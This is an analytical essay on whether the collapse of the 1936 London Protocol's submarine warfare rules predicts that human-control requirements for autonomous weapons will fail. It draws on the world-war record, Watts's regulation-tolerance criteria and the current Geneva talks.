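# Submarine warfare rules as an analogy for human control of autonomous weapons

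## The two sets of rules and the argument that links them

In the first half of the twentieth century, international law required submarines, like other warships, to warn a merchant ship and get the people on board to safety before sinking it. In both world wars, navies abandoned this rule and sank merchant ships without warning. One common explanation is that a submarine had to surface to obey, and a surfaced submarine was easy to destroy. Some writers on military AI expect a similar problem with weapons that choose their own targets. Many governments want a person to stay in control of such weapons, but human decisions take time and often depend on a radio link that an enemy can jam. If human control puts armies at too great a disadvantage in battle, they may drop it, as navies dropped the duty to warn.

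### The cruiser rules

States developed these rules, which lawyers call cruiser rules or prize rules, for surface warships. They protect only merchant ships; a warship could always fire on an enemy warship without warning. Scharre and Lamberth (2022) explain in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* that the rules made this distinction because merchant sailors counted as noncombatants, even though a navy could lawfully cut off the enemy supplies they carried.

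Under the rules, a captain first summoned a merchant ship to stop, and could use force to halt it if it ran. He then sent a party aboard to examine its papers and cargo, a procedure called "visit and search". According to Tucker, in *Visit, Search, Seizure and Destruction of Neutral Vessels and Aircraft*, its purpose was to find out what sort of ship it was and how its owners were using it. If the ship was liable to capture, the captor took it as a prize, put some of his own sailors on board and sent it to port, where a court ruled on the case.

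Sinking a captured ship was the exception. An article in the January 1932 *Proceedings* of the U.S. Naval Institute lists four grounds for it: the ship was unseaworthy, it had an infectious disease on board, the captor had no men to spare for a prize crew, or the enemy was likely to recapture it. Even then, the captor first had to move everyone on board to safety, along with the ship's papers and the mail.

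The 1936 London Protocol explicitly applied all this to submarines. Its wording came from Article 22 of the London Naval Treaty of 1930, which Britain, the United States, France, Italy and Japan had signed. When most of that treaty was about to lapse, the five countries restated the article and invited every other state to accept it. Germany did so within three weeks, and 34 more states followed, as the international lawyer George Grafton Wilson recounts in *The Submarine and Place of Safety*.

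The Protocol contains two rules. The first binds submarines to the same law as surface ships. Under the second, a warship of either kind "may not sink or render incapable of navigation a merchant vessel" until it has put the "passengers, crew and ship's papers in a place of safety". The exceptions are "persistent refusal to stop on being duly summoned" and "active resistance to visit or search". Lifeboats count as a place of safety only if the sea and weather allow it and either land is close or another ship is there to take people aboard. Wilson, writing during the Second World War, thought that people in a place of safety could lose their comforts, but their lives should be at no greater risk than before the attack. He thought the submarine itself would scarcely qualify as a place of safety.

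This made the rule far harder on submarines than its even-handed wording suggests. A submarine alone in mid-ocean had nowhere to put a ship's passengers and crew, so it could not lawfully sink a ship that had stopped for it. The 1932 U.S. Naval Institute article describes such a meeting, which it says would be "merely an exchange of civilities" if the submarine meant to act legally. Because the submarine is slow and its torpedo has a short range, it has to surface close ahead of the merchant ship. It summons the ship, searches it, and then has to let it go, having risked ramming and gunfire and given away its position.

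Oddly, the same writer's main complaint was that the treaty was too lenient. Under the older law, a merchant captain was free to flee, at the risk of damage and capture. The exception for "persistent refusal to stop" made flight grounds for sinking the ship with everyone on board, and merchant ships had good reason to flee from submarines. This is a fair criticism of the drafting, but even on this reading the submarine had to reveal itself to give the summons, and the comparison with autonomous weapons rests on that exposure.

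The 1936 rules have never lapsed. The Swedish legal database lagen.nu lists 53 parties to the *Procès-verbal on Submarine Warfare of the Treaty of London, 1936* and marks it as still in force. Christopher Hart and David Wallace, in the Lieber Institute's *The Silent Service* (2025), found no newer treaty specifically on submarine warfare.

### Autonomous weapons and human control

The US Defense Department defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator" (quoted in JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them*, 2026). To engage a target is to attack it. The attack is triggered by something the weapon's sensors detect in its surroundings, so the person who activated it does not know exactly what it will hit, when or where. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison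 and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by a Stockholm peace research institute and the International Committee of the Red Cross, treats this as the core of the problem.

The definition is broad enough to cover both a gun that shoots down incoming drones and a weapon that searches for people. Weapons that select targets without human supervision are still unusual, according to an article in The Cipher Brief, a security news site. Most systems keep an operator involved and use autonomy for narrower tasks, such as navigating through jamming or guiding a munition at the end of its flight.

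A human control requirement is any rule that a person must approve, supervise or set limits on an autonomous weapon's use of force. Rules of this kind can demand very different things:

- **Approval of each attack.** The weapon finds a target and then waits until a person authorises the attack. Military writers call this having a human "in the loop".
- **Supervision with a veto.** The weapon attacks on its own unless a person who is watching steps in to stop it. This is a human "on the loop".
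- **Limits set in advance.** A commander decides what types of target the weapon may attack, in what area and for how long, and then lets it run.

Boulanin and colleagues recommend combining such measures and also controlling the surroundings, for example by using the weapon only where there are no civilians. Similar terms can mean different things in different documents. Colonel R. Ryan Bell (2025), in *Navigating the Minefield*, a paper for the US Army War College, uses "human-supervised" for systems that need authorisation for every attack. The US directive on autonomous weapons uses "operator-supervised" for systems that can select and attack targets while a person watches.

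The three kinds of control have different requirements during a fight. Approval requires a working communications link and somebody with time to answer. A veto also requires the link, and somebody quick enough to stop the attack. Limits set in advance require neither once the weapon is on its way, but then nobody can call it off if, say, a bus drives into the area.

### The argument in four steps

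The security scholar Herbert Lin (2017) put the comparison briefly in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. States ignored the submarine restrictions "when observing those restrictions compromised combat effectiveness", he wrote, and the laws of war might meet a similar fate once AI-enabled weapons are everywhere. That is a warning about a possibility, and it covers the laws of war in general. Applied to human control and spelled out, the argument goes like this:

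1. The submarine rules failed because obeying them removed the submarine's protection.
2. A rule whose cost of compliance is that high will not survive a major war. (The cost of compliance is what a force loses in survival or effectiveness by obeying the rule in combat.)
3. Human control will impose a similar cost on autonomous weapons.
4. So rules requiring human control will probably fail too.

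The opening claim is about causes, and only the record of the two wars can settle it. The relevant evidence is what orders submarine crews had, how merchant ships behaved towards them, and what other pressures governments faced. There were other pressures. Bell notes that Germany defended its First World War campaign as a reprisal for the British blockade as well as a military necessity. If Germany would have abandoned the rules anyway to retaliate, the danger of surfacing explains less than the argument implies.

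Generalizing from submarines to other rules that put militaries at a disadvantage requires evidence from other weapons. Poison gas is an obvious test, since Germany and Britain had it in the Second World War and did not use it against each other. The legal scholar Sean Watts has compared many such cases to determine which weapons are easier to regulate, and he gives considerable weight to a weapon's effectiveness.

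Whether human control of present-day weapons is as dangerous as surfacing was for submarines seems to depend on the kind of control. When many drones attack at once, an operator who has to approve every interception may be too slow. The Cipher Brief article argues that this can lead to more deaths, including civilian deaths, than letting a supervised system fire within fractions of a second. That is good support for the third premise if human control means approval of each attack. But the system the article prefers is also under human control, since people can veto its actions and set its rules beforehand. So the example shows only that one form of control can be ruinous in one kind of battle.

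These doubts also apply to the conclusion, which is further limited because the second premise is about major wars. A rule that would collapse in a fight for survival between great powers might still hold in the smaller wars that armies fight more often. The argument also assumes there will be a rule to break, but government experts were still sharply split when they met in Geneva in March 2026, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026).

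### What writers take from the history

People who use the submarine comparison agree that the submarine warfare rules collapsed, but disagree about what was wrong with them and so about what to do about autonomous weapons now.

A submarine could always obey the rules by leaving merchant ships alone, but in the open sea and without help it could not obey them and still sink merchant ships that had stopped. Scharre and Lamberth are therefore a little too strong in calling compliance "essentially impossible" and the interwar treaties "effectively pointless", and they themselves mention that states could have agreed to use submarines only against warships. Similarly, an army that cannot supervise an autonomous weapon can choose not to use it, and what matters then is how much the army gives up by doing so. Scharre and Lamberth suggest that banning submarines outright might have worked better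 than regulating their use, partly because a ban is simple and everyone can see when somebody breaks it.

Bell draws on their study for some of his history but gives nearly the opposite advice. He takes two warnings from the submarine case. First, the pressure of war can drive states to abandon their norms, and he expects any country with autonomous weapons to face that pressure when fighting an equal opponent. Second, vague principles cannot govern a weapon that changes how wars are fought. He thinks the interwar treaties failed partly because they lacked clear operational definitions, accountability and transparency. He wants rules that define precisely what is permitted and that others can verify.

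The Protocol fits this diagnosis only in part. It is quite exact about who must reach safety and when a lifeboat counts as a safe place. It is much less clear about when a merchant ship stops counting as one, for instance because it carries guns. The 1932 U.S. Naval Institute article had listed that among the questions the First World War left unclear. Better definitions would have helped there, but they would not have made it any safer for a submarine to surface.

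Bell's practical proposals are stronger than his history because they address the burden of compliance. He would tighten control as autonomy increases. He prefers systems whose operators authorise every attack, followed by systems that attack within limits set by operators who keep watch. He would apply a strong presumption against weapons that attack with no further human input. A weapon that loses its radio link would generally hold its fire. Bell allows exceptions for situations that commanders have vetted and programmed beforehand, within strict limits of area and time, and with a fail-safe such as returning to base. A force under this rule would not always have to choose between keeping a link open and fighting, so it would have a way to comply that submarines in the open ocean did not have.

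He also answers the objection that restrictions give less scrupulous enemies an advantage. He argues that unregulated autonomy produces brittle weapons that an enemy can easily fool, and that it raises the risk of escalation. He relies on other analysts' work, not on trials or combat results, so this is only a reasonable expectation.

John R. Emery's 2020 E-International Relations essay, *Historical and Contemporary Reflections on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, is more hopeful about the long run. Emery agrees that submarines had no room for survivors, and thinks customary law changed almost immediately to reflect this. But he argues that states often use a weapon first and restrain it later. Submarine warfare became far more restrained, but only after two world wars. He would prefer to ban autonomous weapons before anyone uses them, but he doubts that enough states want a ban and takes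 some comfort in the possibility of regulating them later.

The law did not change as neatly as Emery suggests. The Protocol held submarines to the same rules as surface ships, and the US military's law of war manual still does, though it accepts that a rule may apply differently under water. The later restraint has also hardly been tested, because navies that were not fighting a war against merchant shipping had little reason to break the rules about it. In the Lieber Institute article, Hart and Wallace count only three submarine attacks between the end of the Second World War and early 2025, all on warships.

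Emery is much more pessimistic about human control, for reasons unrelated to speed or jamming. People tend to defer to automated systems even when evidence shows the system is wrong, and training does not prevent this. They can also ask a machine for advice and then ignore it. His example of the latter is Bugsplat, American software that estimated civilian deaths from planned air strikes at the start of the 2003 Iraq War. It predicted more than 30 civilian deaths in each of 22 of the 30 strikes planned for the opening day. General Tommy Franks saw the estimates and said, "Go ahead, we're doing all 30," so a rule requiring human approval would have changed nothing.

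## Why the submarine rules broke down

### The danger of surfacing

The submarines of both world wars were surface boats that could submerge for a limited time. In the First World War, most ocean-going submarines had a top surface speed of 10 to 14 knots. Under water they ran on batteries, which could drive an ocean-going German boat at about five knots for 24 to 32 hours. *Submarine Warfare and International Law*, by the international lawyer Mallison, gives these figures and puts the top speed of the destroyers that hunted submarines at 28 to 30 knots. A submarine on the surface could not outrun a destroyer and was too fragile to fight one, so it relied mainly on staying hidden for defence.

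To stop and search a merchant ship, a submarine had to surface and give up the protection of being hidden underwater. *Atlantic U-boat Campaign* (2016), an article in the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online, explains that the submarine could then rarely spare men to sail the captured ship to port and had no room for the ship's crew. The crew therefore had only their own ship's lifeboats.

Britain made the search more dangerous still. It armed merchant ships, and early German submarines (U-boats) had such light guns that even a lightly armed merchant ship could outgun them, according to 1914-1918-online's *Submarines and Submarine Warfare*. It also sent out Q-ships, decoys that looked like harmless freighters but had naval crews and hidden guns. A submarine that tried to search one became "a nearly helpless object of attack", in Mallison's words. Some British ships also flew neutral flags, so a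 submarine captain could not reliably identify a ship through his periscope.

Even an unarmed ship could ram a submarine, as Captain Fryatt of the British steamer *Brussels* tried to do when a U-boat approached. The Germans later captured him, court-martialled him and executed him as a civilian who had unlawfully taken part in combat, according to Mallison's *Claims Concerning Lawful Combatants*. That reasoning was hard to reconcile with Germany's other argument, that the arming of merchant ships justified sinking them without warning.

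In the Second World War, radio made it even more dangerous for a submarine to stop a merchant ship. The British Admiralty again armed its merchant ships, put many of them in convoys and ordered them to report the position of any submarine they sighted. On 1 October 1939 it announced that it had also told them to ram U-boats if they could. *U.S. Policy on Targeting Enemy Merchant Shipping*, by the naval lawyer Robertson, quotes the Nuremberg judgment's account of these measures. Because of the order to report submarines, even an unarmed ship could bring warships and aircraft to attack a submarine that stopped it.

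In December 1939, the British submarine HMS *Salmon* sighted the German liner *Bremen* 2,000 yards away, surfaced and ordered it to stop, as the law required for merchant ships. A German aircraft then appeared and chased the submarine off. The *Bremen* was serving as a troopship, so *Salmon* could lawfully have torpedoed it without surfacing. *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II* (Legro 1994) recounts the incident for a different purpose, but it is one of the war's clearest examples of how following the rules could endanger a submarine and lose it a target.

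### How the orders changed, 1914 to 1941

When the war began, Germany had 28 submarines and planned to use them against British warships. The few captains who went after merchant ships were supposed to follow the cruiser rules, and they achieved little. In December 1914 Admiral Tirpitz, the head of the German navy office, threatened in an interview to blockade Britain with U-boats. He said England "wants to starve us into submission." *Total Rhetoric, Limited War* treats the interview as the start of the German debate.

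On 4 February 1915 Germany declared the waters around Britain and Ireland a war zone in which it would sink enemy merchant ships without warning. In May a U-boat sank the liner *Lusitania*, killing 1,198 people, 128 of them Americans. Three more Americans died on the *Arabic* in August, and President Wilson's government threatened to break off relations. Germany then forbade attacks on passenger liners, returned to the cruiser rules in the North Sea and moved its main effort to the Mediterranean, where few Americans sailed.

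Much the same thing happened in 1916. A new campaign began on 1 March, with orders to spare liners. On 24 March a U-boat torpedoed the French steamer *Sussex*, injuring three Americans. The United States threatened war, and a month after the attack the German government ordered the navy back to the cruiser rules. Admiral Scheer, who commanded the German battle fleet, recalled his U-boats in disgust. Submarines later resumed attacking trade, and by the end of the year some captains were again sinking ships without warning, despite the German government's promise.

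Germany made its final decision on unrestricted submarine warfare in January 1917. The war on land had stalled, the potato crop had failed, and the naval staff had calculated that if U-boats sank 600,000 tons of shipping a month for six months, Britain would have to surrender before American troops could make a difference. The campaign began on 1 February, and the United States declared war on 6 April. By German figures, the U-boats met their target, sinking an average of about 636,000 tons a month from February to July, but Britain did not surrender.

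After the war Britain tried to abolish the submarine. At the Washington conference of 1921–22 the other naval powers refused, and the American statesman Elihu Root proposed rules on its use instead. A submarine that could not capture a merchant ship lawfully would have to let it go, and anyone who broke the rules could face trial "as if for an act of piracy". France never ratified the treaty containing these rules, so it never took effect. Britain tried again in London in 1930, this time with American support. US Secretary of State Henry Stimson warned that in a future war, navies with submarines would feel a "strong temptation, perhaps irresistible temptation" to use them in whatever way worked best at the time. The conference left submarines legal and adopted the rule that became the 1936 Protocol.

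Hitler at first told his U-boat crews to obey the rules because he hoped to avoid a conflict with Britain and the United States. On 3 September 1939, the day Britain declared war, the submarine U-30 sank the British liner *Athenia* without warning, and 112 people died. Hitler and the head of his navy could not believe that a German boat had done it. By October Germany was attacking British merchant ships largely without restriction, and by the following spring Britain was doing the same to German ones, according to Legro.

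The United States waged unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan from its first day in the war. Twenty years earlier, an advisory committee to the American delegation in Washington had predicted that the American sense of fair play would bring down any administration that tried this. The prediction proved wrong. The navy kept its submarine operations secret, and according to an article from the Naval Submarine League, an American association, the public would not have objected even if it had known.

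### Were the rules suicidal?

The same Naval Submarine League article says that following the search rules in the Second World War would have been "virtual suicide". By then, radar, sonar, aircraft and escorted convoys had made the surface far more dangerous. The figures from the First World War suggest that following the rules was less dangerous in that war.

| Period | Orders to U-boats | Tons sunk per month | Source |
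|---|---|---|---|
| February 1915 | No warning required, from the 18th | 60,000 | Weapons and Warfare |
| March 1915 | No warning required | 80,000 | Weapons and Warfare |
| October 1915 – February 1916 | Restricted | 101,000 (average) | Weapons and Warfare |
| February 1917 | Unrestricted | 520,000 | 1914-1918-online |
| April 1917 | Unrestricted | 860,000 | 1914-1918-online |
| August 1917 | Unrestricted, convoys spreading | 472,000 | 1914-1918-online |

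The third row is evidence against the view that the rules were unworkable. Over five months of restricted warfare, U-boats sank 209 ships, more per month than in the first weeks of attacking without warning. The comparison is rough, because about three quarters of these sinkings were in the Mediterranean, far from Britain's main defences, and the source, the military history site Weapons and Warfare, is not the best. Still, U-boats could not have kept this up for five months if surfacing had been suicidal. Surfacing even had an advantage, since a captain who had stopped an unarmed ship could sink it with his deck gun and save his torpedoes, of which the larger boats carried only twelve to sixteen.

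The restricted campaign could not sink 600,000 tons of shipping a month. *8 Rules for U-boats* gives almost 4 million tons as the submarines' total up to the end of 1916, which is probably too high, since it seems to include ships lost to mines and surface raiders. In the seven months from February to August 1917, submarines sank about 4.3 million tons. The increase came partly from dropping the rules and partly from having more submarines, since Germany had about 30 operational boats in early 1915 and 105 in February 1917. But the naval staff's plan to starve Britain quickly depended on attacking without warning.

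Breaking the rules did not make submarines safe either. In March and April 1916, U-boats sank 143 ships, mostly under orders that allowed attacks without warning on everything but liners, and Germany lost four boats. Over the whole war, it lost 229 boats according to 1914-1918-online, or 203 of the 375 it used according to the British minister who spoke at Washington in 1921. These totals cover losses from every cause, including the mines, depth charges and convoy escorts that threatened a submarine whether or not it gave a warning.

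Q-ships were a small part of this effort. In November 1917, Britain had 77 of these decoys in a force of more than 2,900 vessels and aircraft. But decoys could be useful without sinking many submarines, because once submarine captains knew that any freighter might be a Q-ship, every lawful search became risky.

In the First World War, following the rules hurt the U-boat campaign as much by letting ships escape as by increasing U-boat losses. At the Washington Naval Conference, the French admiral de Bon conceded that submarines would have sunk fewer ships by honourable methods, but said "it is impossible to claim that there would have been none". "Suicidal" better describes following the rules in the Second World War, at least in waters that enemy aircraft and escorts patrolled.

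### What else explains the collapse

Germany changed its orders five times between February 1915 and February 1917. The danger of surfacing was constant, so it cannot explain these changes on its own. The American threat varied, and Germany backed down in 1915 and 1916 when Washington threatened to act. It stopped backing down when its leaders believed they could win before American soldiers arrived. Hitler's early restraint looks similar. Legro points out that obeying the rules made U-boats more vulnerable in 1939, but that Germany expected no great advantage from breaking them at once. It had 26 ocean-going boats, only a third of which could be on station at a time, and their commander, Karl Dönitz, thought he needed 300.

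Following the rules meant surfacing, which put submarines in danger, and governments decided from month to month whether to accept that risk. There are several competing explanations for why the rules broke down.

The military lawyer W. Hays Parks thought the interwar rules were a form of arms control, written by Britain and its allies to make submarines useless on humanitarian grounds because they could not get them banned (summarised in Watts 2015, *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War*). There is good evidence for this. Britain had the most to lose from submarines and proposed abolition twice before settling for rules. Mallison independently reads Root's proposals as an attempt to abolish submarines indirectly after the conference had refused to do so.

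But the horror at submarine warfare was real too. The American delegation at Washington received 400,000 letters and telegrams asking for restraints on submarines and 4,000 opposing them. A selfish motive also does not by itself make a rule fail. Parks's explanation works because the rules placed most of their burden on countries with weak surface fleets, which had the most reason to break them. It is a version of the argument that the rules were too burdensome to follow, and it adds who imposed the burden.

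Legro attributes the breakdown mainly to the culture of each navy. The U-boat service trained its men to be aggressive and to attack trade, but taught them so little about telling targets apart that they needed written instructions on the eve of war. The British navy thought submarines were for scouting and attacking warships. Each navy's first serious mistake was consistent with its training. A German captain sank a liner, and the British submarine *Triton* sank another British submarine. Later that month, a German staff officer proposed giving captains "silent approval" to sink darkened ships in waters that only British vessels used, provided the captains wrote in their logs that they had mistaken the ships for warships. Dönitz testified after the war that the navy never issued such an order.

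This account of the *Athenia* is convincing, but it does not explain the whole collapse, and Legro's article is mainly about accidents, not deliberate decisions. The United States is the difficult case for his theory. Legro notes that the American navy, like the British, neglected the submarine between the wars. By his theory it should have been slow to break the rules, but it broke them on its first day in the war. Britain also gave up little by showing restraint, since its surface fleet had already cleared much of Germany's merchant shipping from the seas.

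That imbalance also weakened reciprocity. Scharre and Lamberth argue that in war, armies hold back because they fear enemy retaliation, not international disapproval. A blockaded Germany had few merchant ships at sea for British submarines to sink, so Britain could not threaten to retaliate in kind. The useful threats came from neutrals. During the Spanish Civil War, after attacks on neutral merchant ships, several European powers agreed that submarines that broke the Protocol should be "counter-attacked and, if possible, destroyed".

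Each side's precautions gave the other an excuse to break the rules. A gun on a merchant ship protects it from submarines that ignore the law, but it also endangers submarines that obey the law. German submariners cited the British measures of 1939 in urging their superiors to lift the restrictions. Robertson notes that both sides defended their conduct as reprisal or said that the enemy had made its merchant fleet part of its armed forces.

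The drafting did matter here, because the 1936 text never defines a merchant ship. The question had come up in the earlier negotiations at Washington, where the Italian delegate asked for a definition and Root told him that no term in international law "had been better understood". The Italians then put on record that they understood the term to mean only unarmed ships. A clearer text might have settled whether an armed freighter with orders to radio for help kept its protection. It would not have saved the neutral ships that U-boats sank, whose status was much less doubtful, and it seems very unlikely to have stopped Germany in 1917 or the United States in 1941 from waging unrestricted submarine warfare.

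### The Dönitz judgment and the law today

When the Nuremberg tribunal tried Dönitz, who had led the German navy and succeeded Hitler, it had to decide how far the Protocol still applied. It did not find him guilty over his submarine war against armed British merchant ships, because Britain had made them part of its naval intelligence network. It did convict him of sinking neutral ships and of failing to follow the Protocol's rules on warning and rescue. One of his orders had told captains, "Do not pick up survivors and take them with you."

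The tribunal sentenced Dönitz to ten years in prison, but stated that it had not based the sentence on "his breaches of the international law of submarine warfare". Its main reasons were a British order of May 1940 to sink all vessels on sight in the Skagerrak, the strait between Denmark and Norway, and written evidence from Admiral Chester Nimitz, the wartime commander of the US Pacific Fleet. Nimitz confirmed that the United States had waged unrestricted submarine warfare in the Pacific. He added that US submarines generally did not rescue enemy survivors if doing so would put the submarine in undue extra danger or keep it from its mission.

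Lawyers have disagreed ever since about how this affected the Protocol. In 1955 a US Navy lawyer, Alex Kerr, called it "defunct". Robertson answered a year later that the tribunal had only reduced a punishment and that its finding of guilt still stood. That is the better reading, since the tribunal did convict Dönitz of breaking the Protocol. The naval lawyer Harbin, in *Sinking the "Fellowship of the Sea"*, argues that breaking the Protocol became "an unpunishable offense". That describes what happened to Dönitz, but it goes further than the judgment does.

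Practice since 1945 has been mixed. British submarines left Argentine supply ships alone in the Falklands War of 1982. In the Iran–Iraq War, Iraqi pilots found large ships on radar near the Iranian coast and fired missiles at them from a distance. The pilots could not have stopped and searched a tanker, and Robertson doubts whether the Protocol applies to aircraft. The cruiser rules did not protect the Iranian frigate *IRIS Dena*, which a US submarine sank in March 2026, because it was a warship. *Submarines Cannot Escape the Reach of International Law* (Klein, Purcell and McNally, 2026) cites the attack as a reminder that submarines are still subject to rules on targeting and rescue.

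The Protocol still binds the United States but not China, which, according to Harbin, never signed it. The US Navy's legal handbook repeats the Protocol's duties but lists exceptions. A submarine need not follow those duties if the merchant ship is in a convoy under military escort, has more weapons than it needs against pirates and terrorists, or helps enemy intelligence. The broadest exception requires that the enemy has made its merchant shipping part of its war effort, including work that only sustains the war, and that obeying the Protocol would put the submarine in imminent danger or prevent it from completing its mission. In a long war between major powers, this exception could cover most of the merchant ships a submarine commander would want to sink.

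## Watts's account of which weapons accept regulation

The submarine rules are a single case, so the argument about human control also depends on what happened to rules on other weapons. Watts reviewed the history of more than a dozen kinds of weapon, from poison and the crossbow to nuclear arms. General principles, such as the ban on causing unnecessary suffering, apply to all of them, and Watts wanted to know why states add specific rules for some weapons and refuse them for others. He calls a weapon regulation-tolerant if states have been willing to accept such rules, and regulation-resistant if they have not. He thinks the general principles are still the best guide to what states will regulate, but finds that six traits of the weapons also matter.

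| Criterion | What it asks | Which way it points | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | Does the weapon reach targets that others cannot, or win wars? | Resistance if it does | Nuclear-armed states have rejected specific limits on using nuclear weapons in war |
| Novelty | Is the weapon new, or a version of something familiar? | Either way | States accepted early limits on gas but resisted early limits on nuclear weapons |
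| Deployment | How far have armed forces adopted it? | Tolerance before adoption; afterwards, more resistance to bans than to rules on use | States banned blinding lasers in 1995, before anyone had used them in combat |
| Medical compatibility | Can field hospitals treat the wounds in the usual way? | Resistance if they can, tolerance if they cannot | States banned weapons whose fragments do not show up on X-rays |
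| Disruptiveness | Does it threaten the existing military or social order? | Resistance if it does | The medieval Church banned the crossbow, a threat to mounted nobles, without effect |
| Notoriety | How strongly does the public disapprove of it? | Tolerance if disapproval is strong | Campaigners turned opinion against landmines |

Novelty is the weakest of the six. Watts uses blinding lasers as an example both of a new weapon that states were slow to regulate and of how much easier it is to regulate a weapon before anyone deploys it.

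### Why effectiveness comes first

Watts ranks effectiveness first because armies have weapons to impose their will on an enemy, and states have rarely given up one that does this well. He divides effectiveness into access and the power to win wars. A weapon gives access when it lets an attacker reach forces or weak points that it previously couldn't. Burning fuel, for example, can reach soldiers deep inside a fortified position. Despite the suffering incendiary weapons cause and intense campaigns against them, states agreed only to limit their use where civilians are concentrated.

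Aircraft and other means of delivering weapons also give access. In 1899 states agreed to a five-year ban on dropping explosives from balloons. France, Germany, Japan and Russia did not ratify the 1907 renewal, and the ban did little to restrain bombing in later wars.

Watts's main example of a weapon with the power to win wars is the atomic bomb. He contrasts it with chemical weapons, which were not decisive in the First World War and which states then agreed to ban. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, whose work Scharre and Lamberth summarise, also found that a weapon's effectiveness is arguably what matters most. But she and Watts drew on much the same history, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

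### The submarine by the six criteria

The submarine was a poor candidate for regulation by most of these criteria. It let weaker navies reach ships that a strong surface fleet had been able to protect. It threatened Britain's naval supremacy, and by the Second World War navies had deployed it widely. The novelty criterion is inconclusive, because the vessel was new but its guns and torpedoes were much the same as those of surface ships. Those weapons caused wounds already familiar to doctors, so the medical compatibility criterion suggests the submarine would resist regulation. But that criterion doesn't cover the main complaint about submarines, which was that their crews left people to drown.

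Of Watts's factors, only notoriety clearly favoured regulating submarines. Messages to the American delegation at Washington supported restraint by a hundred to one. Such strong public feeling probably helped to get rules written, but it did not get even the United States to obey them.

Watts says little about the danger of surfacing. He notes that delegates at Washington saw at once that the proposed rules were impracticable, but he puts more weight on Parks's explanation that the rules were arms control in disguise. He thinks Parks's most important point may be that submarines were too effective for any such rules to work.

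Watts's six criteria leave a gap in the argument about human control because none of them directly measures how much a military loses by complying with a rule. This loss is distinct from the weapon's effectiveness. An army can value incendiary weapons highly and still lose little by not using them near civilians. Submarines were effective against trade, and the submarine rules took away much of that usefulness, so the collapse of the rules cannot show whether the weapon's effectiveness or the loss from complying mattered more.

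### Autonomous weapons in 2016 and now

In *Autonomous weapons*, Watts (2016) applied his model to weapons that choose their own targets. He found signs of both tolerance and resistance to regulation, but the signs of resistance were stronger, mainly because nobody knew how effective the weapons would be. He thought it unlikely that states would soon accept a ban or ratify any specific regulation in sufficient numbers.

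This is a little odd, because his earlier study had found that weapons of questionable effectiveness are often easy to regulate. The likely explanation is that armies had already used gas and been disappointed by it, whereas autonomous weapons were largely untested. Scharre and Lamberth point out that states may not want to give up a weapon before they know how useful it is.

Watts's forecast has held for ten years, but the negotiating procedure may explain that just as well as his criteria do. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the 1980 treaty to which states added the ban on blinding lasers, and every party must agree to any new protocol. Reeves, Alcala and McCarthy (2021), in *Challenges in Regulating Lethal Autonomous Weapons Under International Law*, counted at least 26 states that wanted a ban on fully autonomous weapons. The United States, Britain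 and Russia did not support negotiating any treaty, and any one of them could have blocked a protocol regardless of the weapon's traits.

Since then, deployment has changed the most. In 2021 Reeves and colleagues wrote that nobody had fielded fully autonomous weapons. Blanchard, in *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*, now calls them a "battlefield reality" because of the war in Ukraine. States can therefore no longer ban them before anyone uses them, as they did with blinding lasers. By Watts's reasoning, this makes a ban less likely and a rule on use the more realistic aim.

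Reeves and colleagues had warned that states might have only a short time to act, because a technology is much harder to control once it is cheap and widespread. Their example was the Islamic State group, which in 2017 carried out from 60 to more than 100 bombing attacks a month with drones, many built from commercial parts. But acting early is difficult too. A blog post from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2019) cites David Collingridge's argument in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that while a technology is new enough to control, people do not know enough about its harms to justify controlling it.

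Autonomous weapons have also become more notorious. Asia Times, citing the New York Times, describes a Russian drone attack that killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. The drone's operators had programmed it to fly to the station, and an AI system then chose the exact target. On 25 August the president of the ICRC and the UN Secretary-General jointly appealed for binding rules.

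In November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons, The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*. Experts have two years to draft a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. This is more than one would expect from Watts's forecast, but still well short of a treaty.

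Combat is also providing evidence of how well autonomous weapons work, which states previously had to guess. If they prove valuable, states will have a stronger reason to resist limits than the uncertainty Watts described in 2016. Lena Trabucco, writing for the Hoover Institution, finds that efforts to ban a technology usually collapse once it becomes central to military power.

Autonomy does not change medical compatibility, since an explosive causes the same wounds whether a person or a computer chose the target. Disruptiveness still suggests that autonomous weapons will be hard to regulate, but the politics differ. Britain, the leading naval power, wanted to abolish submarines, whereas several of the strongest military powers have opposed a treaty on autonomous weapons. Parks's idea of disguised arms control by the strong therefore does not fit this case well.

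### Bans and rules on use

Watts finds that states have occasionally accepted rules on how to use a widely deployed weapon, while resisting bans on it for long periods. Scharre and Lamberth's survey of past agreements is less encouraging about rules on use. It finds that complete bans, such as those on gas and blinding lasers, usually lasted better than rules that allowed a weapon in some circumstances and not in others. The rules on submarines and aerial bombing were partial in this way, and in wartime states moved from attacking permitted targets to attacking forbidden ones.

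These findings are compatible because Watts mostly asks what states will agree to, while Scharre and Lamberth count an agreement as successful only if it restrains what states do. A rule on use may be easier to sign and also easier to break. Many states accepted the 1936 London Protocol, but no major naval power followed it in the Second World War.

Scharre and Lamberth explain the success of arms control by its desirability and feasibility. Desirability depends on how a weapon's military value compares with how horrible people think it is. Feasibility depends on whether states understand clearly what the rule forbids, whether they can check on each other, how many of them have to cooperate, and whether they are able to comply. Scharre and Lamberth treat the ability to comply as a separate condition. States at first held back in using submarines and bombers, but gave up that restraint once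 they found in wartime how hard the rules were to follow. This condition is much closer to the argument about surfacing than any of Watts's six criteria.

Scharre and Lamberth's preference for bans is less convincing. As they partly acknowledge, states tend to ban weapons they do not value much, so the bans may have lasted because the weapons were easy to give up. The bans on crossbows and on bombing from balloons were also fairly simple, but neither stopped a useful weapon. The submarine cannot show whether a ban would have worked, because Britain never persuaded all the main naval powers to abolish it.

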